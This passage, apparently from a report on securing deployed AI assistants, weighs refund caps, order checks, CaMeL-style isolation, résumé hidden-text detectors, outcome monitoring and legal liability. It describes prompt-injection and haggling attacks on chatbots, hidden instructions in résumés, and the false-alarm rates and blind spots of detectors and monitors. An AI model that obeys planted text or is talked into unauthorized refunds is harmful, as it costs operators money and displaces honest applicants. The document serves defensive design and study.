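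In the simplest design, the model decides on refunds using a policy in its system prompt, and the refund tool pays any amount up to a cap. With a cap of £500, the expected loss is 10 × 0.63 × £500, or £3,150 a month, and a cap of £50 reduces it to £315. The cap limits each refund however skilled the customer is, while a filter's success depends on what customers try.

The cap must apply to each customer's total. If it applies only to each refund, and all ten customers keep going for the full 200 messages, they average one success each. The loss then rises to £5,000 or £500, and higher if a customer finds a method that works every time.

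In a safer design, the model proposes a refund and code checks the order record. The code takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the conversation, and confirms that the order belongs to that customer, is less than thirty days old and has not already been refunded. It takes the refund amount and destination from the order record. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example of the destination check. When a customer insisted on a refund to a different payment account, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

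If all ten hostile customers have orders older than thirty days, the check prevents the entire loss. Suppose instead that two of them bought something last week and falsely report a fault. The record can't disprove their claims, and the model has little reason to refuse a claim that honest customers also make, so assume both succeed.

| Design | Monthly loss, £500 cap | Monthly loss, £50 cap |
|---|---|---|
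| The model decides | £3,150 | £315 |
| Code checks the order; no hostile customer has an eligible one | £0 | £0 |
| Code checks the order; two hostile customers have eligible ones and lie about a fault | £1,000 | £100 |

The remaining risk is ordinary refund fraud, which would work just as well on a web form. The check creates a problem for honest customers who have a good reason for an exception, such as a month in hospital, so the shop needs to give them a way to reach a person.

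In the third design, a person approves any refund above the £50 cap. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test of this arrangement. A support agent with authority to refund up to $500 received a request for $899 and opened a ticket for a billing administrator. The agent's reply cited the limit correctly, but a shop should still make the payment system enforce it, since a model that stays within a limit in one conversation may exceed it in the next.

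Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a month, 200 of them for more than £50, and each human review costs £4. The reviews cost £800 a month. Without the order check, lowering the cap from £500 to £50 saves £2,835, so the reviews are clearly worth paying for. With the order check, the lower cap saves at most £900, and only if the reviewer rejects both false claims.

Only two requests in 200 are false here, and a reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary probably won't reject them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Human approval is worthwhile when the reviewer gets evidence that the model and the records lack, such as a photograph of the fault or the returned item.

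### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Some assistants also read text from people who aren't in the conversation. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to go through the support inbox and refund everyone who reports a faulty kettle. Any of those emails could contain an instruction to the assistant.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. One of their six designs splits the work between two models. The planning model sees the staff member's request and can use tools, but it never sees the emails. Those go to a reading model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes the reading model's answers along without showing them to the planning model.

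CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, develops this idea. Its planning model writes a short program before the reading model processes any emails. For each email, the program uses the reading model to check whether the sender reports a faulty kettle and to find the order number, then calls the refund tool with that number. The software that runs the program tracks where every value came from, so it can block a refund if the order doesn't belong to the sender.

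An email that tells the assistant to change an account's address now has no effect, because the program has no step for doing that. Someone who falsely reports a fault by email can still get a refund if the order is eligible.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate test with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

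Nearly all of that security gain came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, none of the attacks in the test succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. For an operator using one of the strongest models, CaMeL is therefore mainly useful against better attacks than those in the test. Peters-Gill and colleagues think such attacks are a concern because large-scale adaptive testing has found weaknesses in every leading model it covered. They also found that the protection does not carry over between agents. If one protected agent passes an outsider's text to another as part of a request, the receiving agent treats it as trusted.

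This protection has much larger drawbacks for small models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. It stopped almost every attack, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and tokens per task more than tripled. The main problem was that these models often wrote programs that would not run.

Other tests give different results for how much usefulness an operator must give up. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on but became far less useful, while a newer design called Randori came close to the same security without that loss. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear fall in attack success from a simplified control built on CaMeL's core principle. That control left out the separate reading model, so the result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself, but it gives operators reason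 for caution if their vendor has copied only part of a design. In much of customer support, the right action depends on what the agent reads, and the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most defences cannot handle such tasks.

A more basic problem for shops is that CaMeL and similar designs trust the user and distrust everyone else. Xu and colleagues' alternative, CapLite, lets an agent send money only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. That protects an employee from a stranger's email. But when the customer is the manipulator, the shop can't trust the request, so it has to take the amount from the order record.

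Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer two designs that work better against a hostile customer. In one, the model only matches the customer's message to an item on a fixed menu, such as "show my last order", and ordinary software carries it out. This prevents customers from talking the assistant into anything that isn't on the menu, but it also means the assistant can't handle unusual requests from honest customers.

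The other design deletes the customer's message before the assistant writes its answer. If someone asks for a price on a car, the model turns the question into a database search, and the software then removes the question. The model writes its reply from the search results alone, so any pressure for a discount is gone by then. This would probably have prevented the one-dollar Tahoe. But the reply can't address anything in the message that the search left out.

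### When the output is the decision

Least privilege helps less with grading and hiring tools. An operator can remove a résumé screener's access to email, databases and the web, but that doesn't stop an applicant who only wants a high score. Taken literally, Willison and Bista's rule forbids automated screening, because applicants have no right to set their own scores, and so a model that has just read a résumé should have no power to score it either.

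Isolation still limits the damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving each résumé to a separate copy of the model, which returns only a score or fixed fields such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the candidates. A manipulated résumé can still raise its own score but can't lower a rival's. With fixed fields, the applicant must also get a specific false fact into the record, and an employer can check a claim of ten years' experience more easily than a general impression of excellence.

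**Scoring the visible page.** An employer can score only the text that a reader would see, as *ResumeShield* does. This deals with almost everything that Zhang and colleagues searched for at hireEZ. It is also fairer than rejecting every flagged file, because an applicant flagged by mistake would lose only text that no recruiter could have seen. The software needs a threshold for faint or tiny type, since a machine may read grey letters that a person would miss. This method does not address lies or boasts in the visible text.

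**Second readers.** A second model adds less protection than it seems to, because models share weaknesses. If a trick fooled each of two models 20% of the time and their errors were independent, it would fool both 4% of the time. If tricks carried over as often as they did from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the replays by Jain and colleagues, the figure would be about 14%. Sending every disagreement to a person also takes a lot of staff time. The three models that Mu and colleagues compared disagreed so often that people would have to read almost four-fifths of the applications.

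A human second reader is more useful in exams. In the Estonian experiment, the planted sentence raised marks by more than twice the usual difference between GPT-4.1 and the examiners. If a person and a model marked each essay separately, a gap of that size would often stand out, and another examiner could settle the mark. Smaller increases would still go unnoticed. This arrangement would save one of the two human readings in exams that two people now mark, but none in exams that only one person marks.

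**Human decisions.** Leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person looks at more than the score. Recruiters who just click "approve" on a ranked list mostly repeat the model's opinion. Reading each résumé before seeing its score lets them form their own. A screener that returns fixed fields can also cite the résumé line behind each one, so the recruiter can check a claim in seconds.

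### Whether the savings survive

These rules bring back some of the staff costs that companies buy AI systems to avoid, but the refund assistant still saves the shop most of that money. If staff handled all 1,000 requests at £4 each, the shop would pay £4,000 a month. With an order check and human approval above £50, it pays £800 and saves £3,200, or four-fifths of that, before the cost of running the assistant.

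The answer changes if the shop sells mainly furniture and 900 of the 1,000 requests exceed £50. The reviews would then cost £3,600 to prevent at most £900 of fraud, so the shop should raise the cap and rely on the order check, which costs almost nothing per request.

Isolating untrusted text costs more. If CaMeL's average loss of 21.6 points applied to the shop's inbox, staff would have to finish about 216 more tasks in every 1,000, at a cost of £864. The cost would be £536 with the strongest models. That is poor value if the worst possible outcome is a £50 refund, but reasonable if the assistant can open every customer's account.

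The objection is strongest in hiring, where the screener saves time by leaving some résumés unread. At three minutes each, 1,000 résumés take a recruiter 50 hours. Reading only the screener's top 100 takes five hours, but then the recruiter never reads the résumé of an honest applicant whom manipulators have pushed down to 105th place.

A slightly longer shortlist can fix this with little extra work. Suppose 1% of 1,000 applicants manipulate their résumés, as at hireEZ, and the screener scores every file separately. The ten manipulators can then push an honest applicant down by at most ten places. A recruiter who reads the top 110 instead of the top 100 spends an extra half hour and sees every honest applicant who would have made the top 100 without manipulation. If 10% manipulate their résumés, the recruiter has to read 200, which takes ten hours, still 40 hours less than reading all 1,000.

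## Monitoring: finding manipulation after launch

Checks in ordinary code stop only the failures that somebody foresaw, and only if the checks are written correctly. Meta's code for comparing email addresses was faulty, for example, and the company took 44 days to notice. Operators therefore also need ways to find manipulation that has already worked.

### What to record

David C advises operators to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, along with its tool calls. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also advises logging the sources the system retrieved and any changes to its plug-ins. It warns that without such records, it can be hard to prove how someone manipulated the system or what data they reached. For the kettle shop, this means keeping the customer's messages, the assistant's replies and refusals, the details of each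 tool call, and what finally happened to the order.

Failed tool calls deserve particular attention. David C reasons that attackers usually have to refine their method, so failed calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds. If the assistant tries three times in one chat to refund an order and the payment system rejects it each time, someone should read that chat. Repeated refusals by the assistant are a weaker signal, because honest customers also repeat themselves when an assistant misunderstands them.

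A log of refusals also misses attempts that the model ignores without comment, as the leading models in the Wharton experiment nearly always did. Schools and employers need to look for planted text directly. The best sign of it is a mismatch between the text visible on a page and the text software extracts from it.

### Two detectors for résumés

hireEZ uses two detectors that look for this mismatch in different ways. Zhang and colleagues compared them on 62,029 résumés.

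The first detector starts with rule-based software that flags any text in the PDF that is tiny, is close to the background colour, or leaves almost no ink on the page. This flags about 2% of résumés. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screener or an accident of formatting.

The second detector turns every page into an image and gives a vision model both the images and the extracted text. The model looks for words in the text that a person would not see on the page.

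| | Rules, then a model's judgement | Page image compared with extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés flagged | 793 | 602 |
| Precision (estimated share of flags that were correct) | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |

The second detector's flags are correct more often, but it misses more manipulated résumés. The researchers estimate that the two detectors together found about 724 manipulated résumés, of which the first caught 94% and the second 77%. The true shares are lower if both detectors missed some. The second detector's false alarms often came from the model labeling visible text as hidden.

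When both detectors flagged a résumé, the researchers confirmed manipulation in all 100 cases they checked. When only one did, the flag was correct 60% of the time for the cheap detector and 48% for the expensive one. An employer could therefore run the cheap detector on every résumé and the expensive one only on those the cheap one flags. For 10,000 résumés, this would cost about $3, compared with $135 for running both on all of them, but it would miss about seven manipulated résumés that only the expensive detector catches.

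General-purpose detectors did much worse. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were manipulated. PromptArmor caught seven and PromptGuard caught five. DataSentinel caught 87, but only 0.9% of the résumés it flagged were manipulated, which implies that it flagged well over 9,000 of the 10,000.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for text that reads like an instruction, but most hidden text in résumés contains none. Once the software has extracted it, a hidden list of skills looks like any other list of skills. Résumés are also long, so a short planted passage is easy to miss. The researchers chose the 100 manipulated résumés from those that both of hireEZ's detectors had flagged, which favours those detectors but can't explain why PromptArmor and PromptGuard missed more than 90% of them.

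Detectors for chat assistants and other agents have a similar problem. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the records that agents fetch through their tools, including orders and bookings from a simulated customer-service system. False positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard, the better of the two filters that Li and colleagues tested on exam answers, gave its maximum score to a harmless message confirming a password update. With its threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95% of attacks in a benchmark that included inputs from its training data and 2% in another.

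False alarms also add up over a task. One detector that flagged 3.5% of harmless records would have interrupted 12.4% of tasks, because most tasks involve several records. Liu recommends testing a detector on the agent's own tool outputs, which for a shop would mean its real order records and help pages.

### What a flag proves

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them have manipulated their résumés. A detector that catches 90% of the manipulated résumés and has a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 manipulators and 99 of the 9,900 honest applicants. An employer that automatically rejected everyone flagged would reject more honest applicants than manipulators.

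In general, the share of flags that are correct is

π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

where π is the share of résumés that are manipulated, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. The result depends heavily on π and f:

| Manipulated, out of 10,000 | False positive rate | Guilty flagged | Innocent flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
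| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

hireEZ's first detector reaches 86% because its false positive rate is only about 0.2%.

Operators can't eliminate false alarms by acting only on high-scoring flags. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs of attack in an agent's sequence of actions. In one test it raised fourteen false alarms and gave twelve of them a probability of attack above 0.99. Some involved agents that had opened an outside website for a legitimate reason, and others involved routine maintenance that looked like an intrusion.

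Hidden text has many harmless causes. Zhang and colleagues found decorative text, leftovers from file conversion, and oddly formatted headers. Hidden text can also come with a template, as Kingery notes, so even a correct flag does not prove that the applicant knew the text was there.

Repeated flags may add no evidence beyond the first. If an innocent applicant sends the same file to 50 employers that use the same detector, one decorative line can produce 50 flags. If all 50 employers automatically reject flagged files, the applicant is rejected by all of them and probably never learns why.

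Students face a similar risk over a whole degree. If each piece of work has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a student who submits 40 pieces has a 33% chance of at least one. Text pasted from a web page or slides can carry invisible formatting. Some teachers hide requirements in assignments to catch cheating, but a screen reader may read one aloud to a blind student, who then follows it in good faith. Students may have trouble answering an accusation of cheating based on text they have never seen.

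A flag therefore justifies a human review, but not an automatic rejection or a charge of misconduct. At two minutes each, reviewing the 189 flags in the example would take a little over six hours. The reviewer needs the original file and the suspect passage, which both hireEZ detectors identify. The employer can remove the hidden text and score the résumé again, regardless of who put the text there. An instruction to an AI is stronger evidence of intent than a list of skills, but the employer should still ask the applicant about it before deciding that they cheated.

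Employment lawyers give similar advice. In Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, Kevin Kim recommends teaching recruiters when to escalate a suspicious file, leaving final decisions to people, and keeping records in case someone challenges a decision.

In *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*, Flanagan (2026) considers detection a stopgap and wants employers to make the real decision in structured interviews. Flanagan retells how a chief executive accidentally found about 1,500 characters of white text in a résumé. An interview would probably expose an unqualified candidate, but it can't help an honest applicant who lost the interview slot to that candidate.

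In customer service, the response to a flag can be milder. The shop can pass the conversation to a member of staff before paying any refund, which delays an honest customer by a few minutes. Closing the account would do far more harm if the flag were wrong.

### Watching outcomes instead of conversations

Monitors that check what a model reads or writes have to distinguish manipulation from the many different things honest people say. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor that looked for unusual replies. It seemed promising at first, but its false positive rate reached 92% when the inputs became as varied as real ones. Comparing each reply only with earlier replies to the same test input cut the rate to 30%. The monitor still caught only 60% of the attacks in which the model carried out a planted instruction without leaving a trace in its reply.

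Better training data can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In applications from its training data, a standard probe flagged a median of 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training on closely matched harmless examples cut that to 11%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. But the retrained probe still flagged many harmless cases in new applications.

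Outcomes are often easier to check because the operator knows what should never happen. The kettle shop can list every refund on an order more than thirty days old, and each one is either an exception that staff approved or a mistake. Meta could have counted the reset links sent to addresses that were not on the account. The count should have been zero, regardless of what users said. A daily count would probably have exposed the problem within a day or so, unless it relied on the same faulty comparison.

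This kind of check also covers failures that have little to do with the conversation. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five of 602 breached organisations reported an attack on an AI model or application. Causes often included compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services, which an operator reading only chat transcripts could easily miss.

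Some outcomes look suspicious only when counted together. Suppose the shop normally pays 30 refunds a day, and a trick that customers share online adds 200 undeserved ones over a month, or about seven a day. If legitimate refunds arrive independently, the daily total typically varies by about √30, or 5.5, so seven extra refunds could easily be due to chance. Over a week, the normal total is 210 and the typical variation is about 14.5, so 47 extra refunds stand out. Real refunds vary more than this, for example after Christmas, which the shop would need to allow for.

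By watching outcomes, an operator finds a loss only after it has happened, and can't distinguish a customer who lies about a broken kettle from one whose kettle really broke. This method also works less well for grading and hiring, where the outcome is a judgement that may be wrong. A school can have a teacher mark a random sample of essays without seeing the AI's marks, but an employer may wait months to learn that it hired the wrong person.

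Outcome records intrude less on users' privacy than full transcripts do. To spot unusual refunds, the shop needs only the account, the order, the amount and the date. A transcript may also contain a customer's illness, family troubles or home address, and most of those customers have done nothing wrong. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

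Investigators would prefer to keep logs for longer. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, warns that the standard 90 days is too short. Its main example is spying software that stayed undetected for 393 days on average, which is a much harder case than a customer trying to get a refund. But if Meta had kept its logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the records of the first two weeks of the Instagram takeovers. A reasonable compromise is to keep tool calls and outcomes for a year and delete ordinary transcripts after a few months, except those connected to a flag or a complaint. The operator could then still find old losses, but might not be able to reconstruct how the customer caused them.

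### How quickly operators notice

The best figures on detection speed cover computer intrusions in general, not the manipulation of AI assistants. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure from IBM, an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it.

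The figures differ partly because Mandiant reports a median and IBM reports a mean, and a few very long intrusions can raise a mean a great deal. The two companies also studied different organisations. Both figures leave out incidents that nobody discovered, and small manipulations are especially likely to go undiscovered.

SecureWorld also reports that breaches lasting more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones, and attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. That claim is too strong, because large and complicated breaches probably cost more and also take longer to contain.

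Noticing an attack helps little if nobody knows how to stop it. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields and found that 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed it would take an hour or less. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* that 71% of organisations in a separate ISACA survey had never run an exercise for an AI incident. A shop can run a simple exercise in an afternoon by switching off the refund tool and checking that customers can still reach a person.

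### Learning from outsiders

Organisations often learn of an attack from someone else. In Mandiant's cases, 52% of organisations found the evidence first, outside parties alerted 34%, and the attackers informed the other 14%.

**Bug bounties.** An operator that offers bounties pays only for successful attempts, while a company that hires testers by the day also pays for failures like El Yadini's first 129. The $50,000 that De Ceukelaire's work earned is small compared with the damage some of those flaws could have done. The reward has to compete with what the finder could gain by misusing the flaw. A $500 bounty would outweigh the gain from a flaw that gets someone a free kettle, but it would not tempt someone who can sell stolen Instagram names for thousands of dollars.

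A bounty programme also needs someone to read the reports, as Eurostar's lost message shows, and its rules have to cover manipulation of the assistant as well as ordinary software bugs. Bounties do not measure how secure an assistant is, because researchers have no reason to report failed attempts.

**Complaints.** Victims often notice manipulation before the operator does, but the operator finds out only if they can report it. Some of the Instagram owners could not reach a human, as MacRumors (2026) also reported. Even if nine-tenths of the takeovers happened in the final weekend, about 2,000 owners would have lost their accounts before then. If one in a hundred of them had reached a person, Meta would have had 20 very similar complaints to investigate. The complaint channel should not depend on the assistant that customers are complaining about, and staff need a way to group similar reports.

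**Public incident records.** The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and the independent AI Incident Database collects reports of them. Operators can use these records to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere and test their own systems for the same weaknesses. For instance, a court outside Brazil could have read about the hidden instructions in Parauapebas and started checking the filings it receives.

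The records depend heavily on press coverage, so they contain many incidents with embarrassing screenshots and few in which a user quietly obtained a discount. The OECD's summaries can also be AI-generated, as its account of the Bahia case was, so an operator should read the original report before acting on one. The records would be more useful if companies also submitted incidents that never reached the news, along with the number of attempts and how long the company took to notice.

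## Liability: who bears the loss

An operator usually discovers an undeserved refund or a hijacked account only after someone has lost money. Courts have ruled on very few cases of manipulated AI, so lawyers mostly have to apply older rules about contracts, negligence and fraud. Those rules treat an honest customer very differently from one who tricked the system.

### Honest customers and wrong answers

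The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

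The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that it made no difference whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

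Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare for the same flights. That may have been generous, because damages for misrepresentation should put claimants where they would have been without the false statement, and Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. By treating the reduced fare as the flights' market value, Rivers in effect gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had promised.

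The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts. Hedley called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis in a message to a mailing list for lawyers (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Sookman sees it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it never gave the tribunal. A company that produced a clear term, or showed that it had tested its chatbot carefully, might do better.

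### Customers who know better

Hinojosa would hold businesses to their chatbots' promises under the law of agency. An agent has actual authority to do what the business has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the business's own conduct would lead a reasonable outsider to think was permitted. A shop that puts its name on a chat window and calls it customer service may give the impression that the chatbot can agree prices.

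The two doctrines can lead to very different payments. Under misrepresentation, customers recover what they lost by relying on the statement, while under apparent authority there is a contract, so they get the bargain itself. With the 80% discount, the customer would get a deposit back for misrepresentation, or £6,400 off under apparent authority. *Moffatt* supports Hinojosa's view that companies should answer for their chatbots, but Rivers did not decide the case on apparent authority.

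Both doctrines protect only customers whose belief was reasonable. Hinojosa argues that consumers cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. That is true of someone who asks once about the return period, but much less true of someone who has spent an hour pushing the chatbot to increase a discount. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct made the UK discount case easier to resolve.

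An operator can also rely on unilateral mistake, where only one side is wrong about a term of the contract. Courts normally hold people to what they appeared to agree to, but not when the other side knew about the mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a website priced S$3,854 printers at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. Singapore's Court of Appeal held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was a mistake.

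The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that US courts often follow, also lets a party cancel some contracts if the other side's fault caused the mistake. This rule fits manipulation well, because the customer caused the error rather than just noticing it. If the customer also lied, for example about a manager's approval, the operator can cancel for fraud and demand its money back.

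| What the customer did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Asked a plain question and relied on a plausible wrong answer | The operator pays, as in *Moffatt* |
| Haggled openly and got a modest discount | Uncertain; depends on whether the chatbot seemed able to set prices |
| Pushed until the price was absurd | The operator can refuse |
| Lied about who they were or what someone had approved | The operator can cancel and recover its money |

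Open haggling is the difficult case, because persistence is not deceit and people often keep the discounts they win by haggling with salespeople. If a shop lets its chatbot discuss prices, it should probably honour a 10% discount that a customer got by asking four times. A notice in the chat window that only the checkout price counts would make relying on such a promise much less reasonable. Hinojosa opposes letting businesses use boilerplate disclaimers to escape liability, but a short notice where the customer is typing is more useful than a clause deep in the terms.

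To use any of these defences, the operator needs the whole conversation, not just a screenshot of the final promise. A shop that deletes ordinary transcripts after a few months should still keep any in which the assistant promised money or a price.

### Owners of hijacked accounts

Third parties who never spoke to the assistant have a stronger moral claim than a haggling customer, but often a weaker legal one. To win a negligence claim, they must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss that the law recognises. California generally holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee.

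Carelessness looks fairly easy to argue in the Instagram takeovers, because Meta's system was supposed to compare the email addresses and did not do so properly. Loss is harder to argue, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and many owners mainly lost time and peace of mind. Meta could also point out that the victims it counted had not turned on two-factor authentication, but that argument seems weak, since Meta let people use accounts without it.

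European owners are better placed to claim compensation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, and it gives people a right to compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and that fear of misuse can count as damage. The regulation also gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches to the regulator. American states have their own notification laws, under which Meta filed its notices. Notification doesn't compensate people, but they need to know about a breach before they can claim for it.

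Liability can change what an operator finds worth buying. In the earlier example, ten hijackings a month cost the owners $500 each and the operator $20 each, and a control that would stop them all costs $2,000 a month. If the law makes the operator pay a share s of the owners' losses, the control is worth buying when

200 + 5,000 × s > 2,000

or once s exceeds 36%. Few people sue over $500, so reaching that share would probably take class actions or a regulator.

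### Honest applicants who lose their place

An honest applicant who loses a place on the shortlist to a manipulated résumé has almost no claim. Employers generally owe strangers no duty to pick the best candidate, and discrimination law covers only traits such as race, age and disability. Data-protection law doesn't help much either. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act requires reasonable steps to check that personal information is accurate before using it, and argues that an applicant's score is personal information. But the honest applicant's own score may be accurate, since the false score is the manipulator's.

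The loss is also too small and uncertain to sue over. If an interview is worth $200 to an applicant, no lawyer will take the case, even if the applicant somehow learns what happened.

Regulators can enforce the EU's AI Act even if no victim comes forward. The Act classes systems that screen job applicants or evaluate students' learning as high-risk. Article 15 requires their providers, usually the vendors, to make them resilient against outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err. Hidden instructions in a résumé seem to fit that description. Because the article refers to "unauthorised third parties", a vendor might object that the employer invited the applicant to upload a file. A regulator would probably answer that the invitation did not extend to changing the score.

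 Employers and schools must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing their content. But the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. It covers the kettle shop's assistant, but not a screener that never talks to the applicant.

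### Vendors as agents

An employer that loses money through a manipulated screener will look first at its contract with the vendor. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Under such a cap, if the screener costs $12,000 a year and a bad hire costs $50,000, the employer would bear at least $38,000 even if it proved the vendor was at fault. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, helps only if it extends to manipulation. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* advises employers to ask vendors how they detect hidden text. The answer protects the employer more if the vendor also puts it in the contract.

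Job applicants have no contract with the vendor, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California let some of them sue one in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software discriminates by race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies using the software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

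Workday argued that anti-discrimination law did not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, because the statutes also cover an employer's agents, and employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. By contrast, she said, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its product takes no part in the decision.

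Lin also worried about a gap in the law. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. If vendors could not be agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. A similar gap arises when a vendor knows its screener obeys hidden text and sells it to employers that don't know this.

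In her ruling, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims. According to Strydom, nobody has yet proved discrimination, and a hearing on whether the case can proceed as a full class action is due on 9 March 2027.

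Strydom stresses that the court has separated what Workday's own AI does from criteria that employers choose. On that reasoning, the vendor would be responsible if its screener failed to ignore white text, while the employer would be responsible for deciding to reject everyone below a certain score. But *Mobley* is about discrimination, and losing to an applicant who cheated is not discrimination. Outranked applicants could use the case to argue about who should answer to them, but it doesn't give them grounds to sue.

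Employers cannot rely on the vendor's evidence either. Strydom reports that the court let Workday withhold its bias tests of one tool because Workday's lawyers had used them to give legal advice. An employer that may have to defend its screening needs its own tests.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

Under California's AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An airline in California could not use the argument that Rivers rejected in *Moffatt*.

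The section will probably matter less in manipulation cases, because an operator whose assistant gave away an account will blame the attacker, not the AI's autonomy. The section expressly preserves evidence about other people's fault, and it also preserves arguments about causation and foreseeability. It is getting harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, as even general employment blogs now warn about hidden text. The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* tells employers to test whether simple injections can manipulate their own systems.

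### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A company that sells software under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if someone else built it.

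These rules are strict, but they cover few of the losses that manipulation usually causes. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A shop pays an undeserved refund | No, because companies cannot claim and lost money alone does not count |
| An assistant reveals a customer's address | No, but data-protection law may |
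| An honest applicant loses an interview | No |
| An outsider gets an assistant to delete a customer's family photos | Yes, unless the customer can restore them at no cost |
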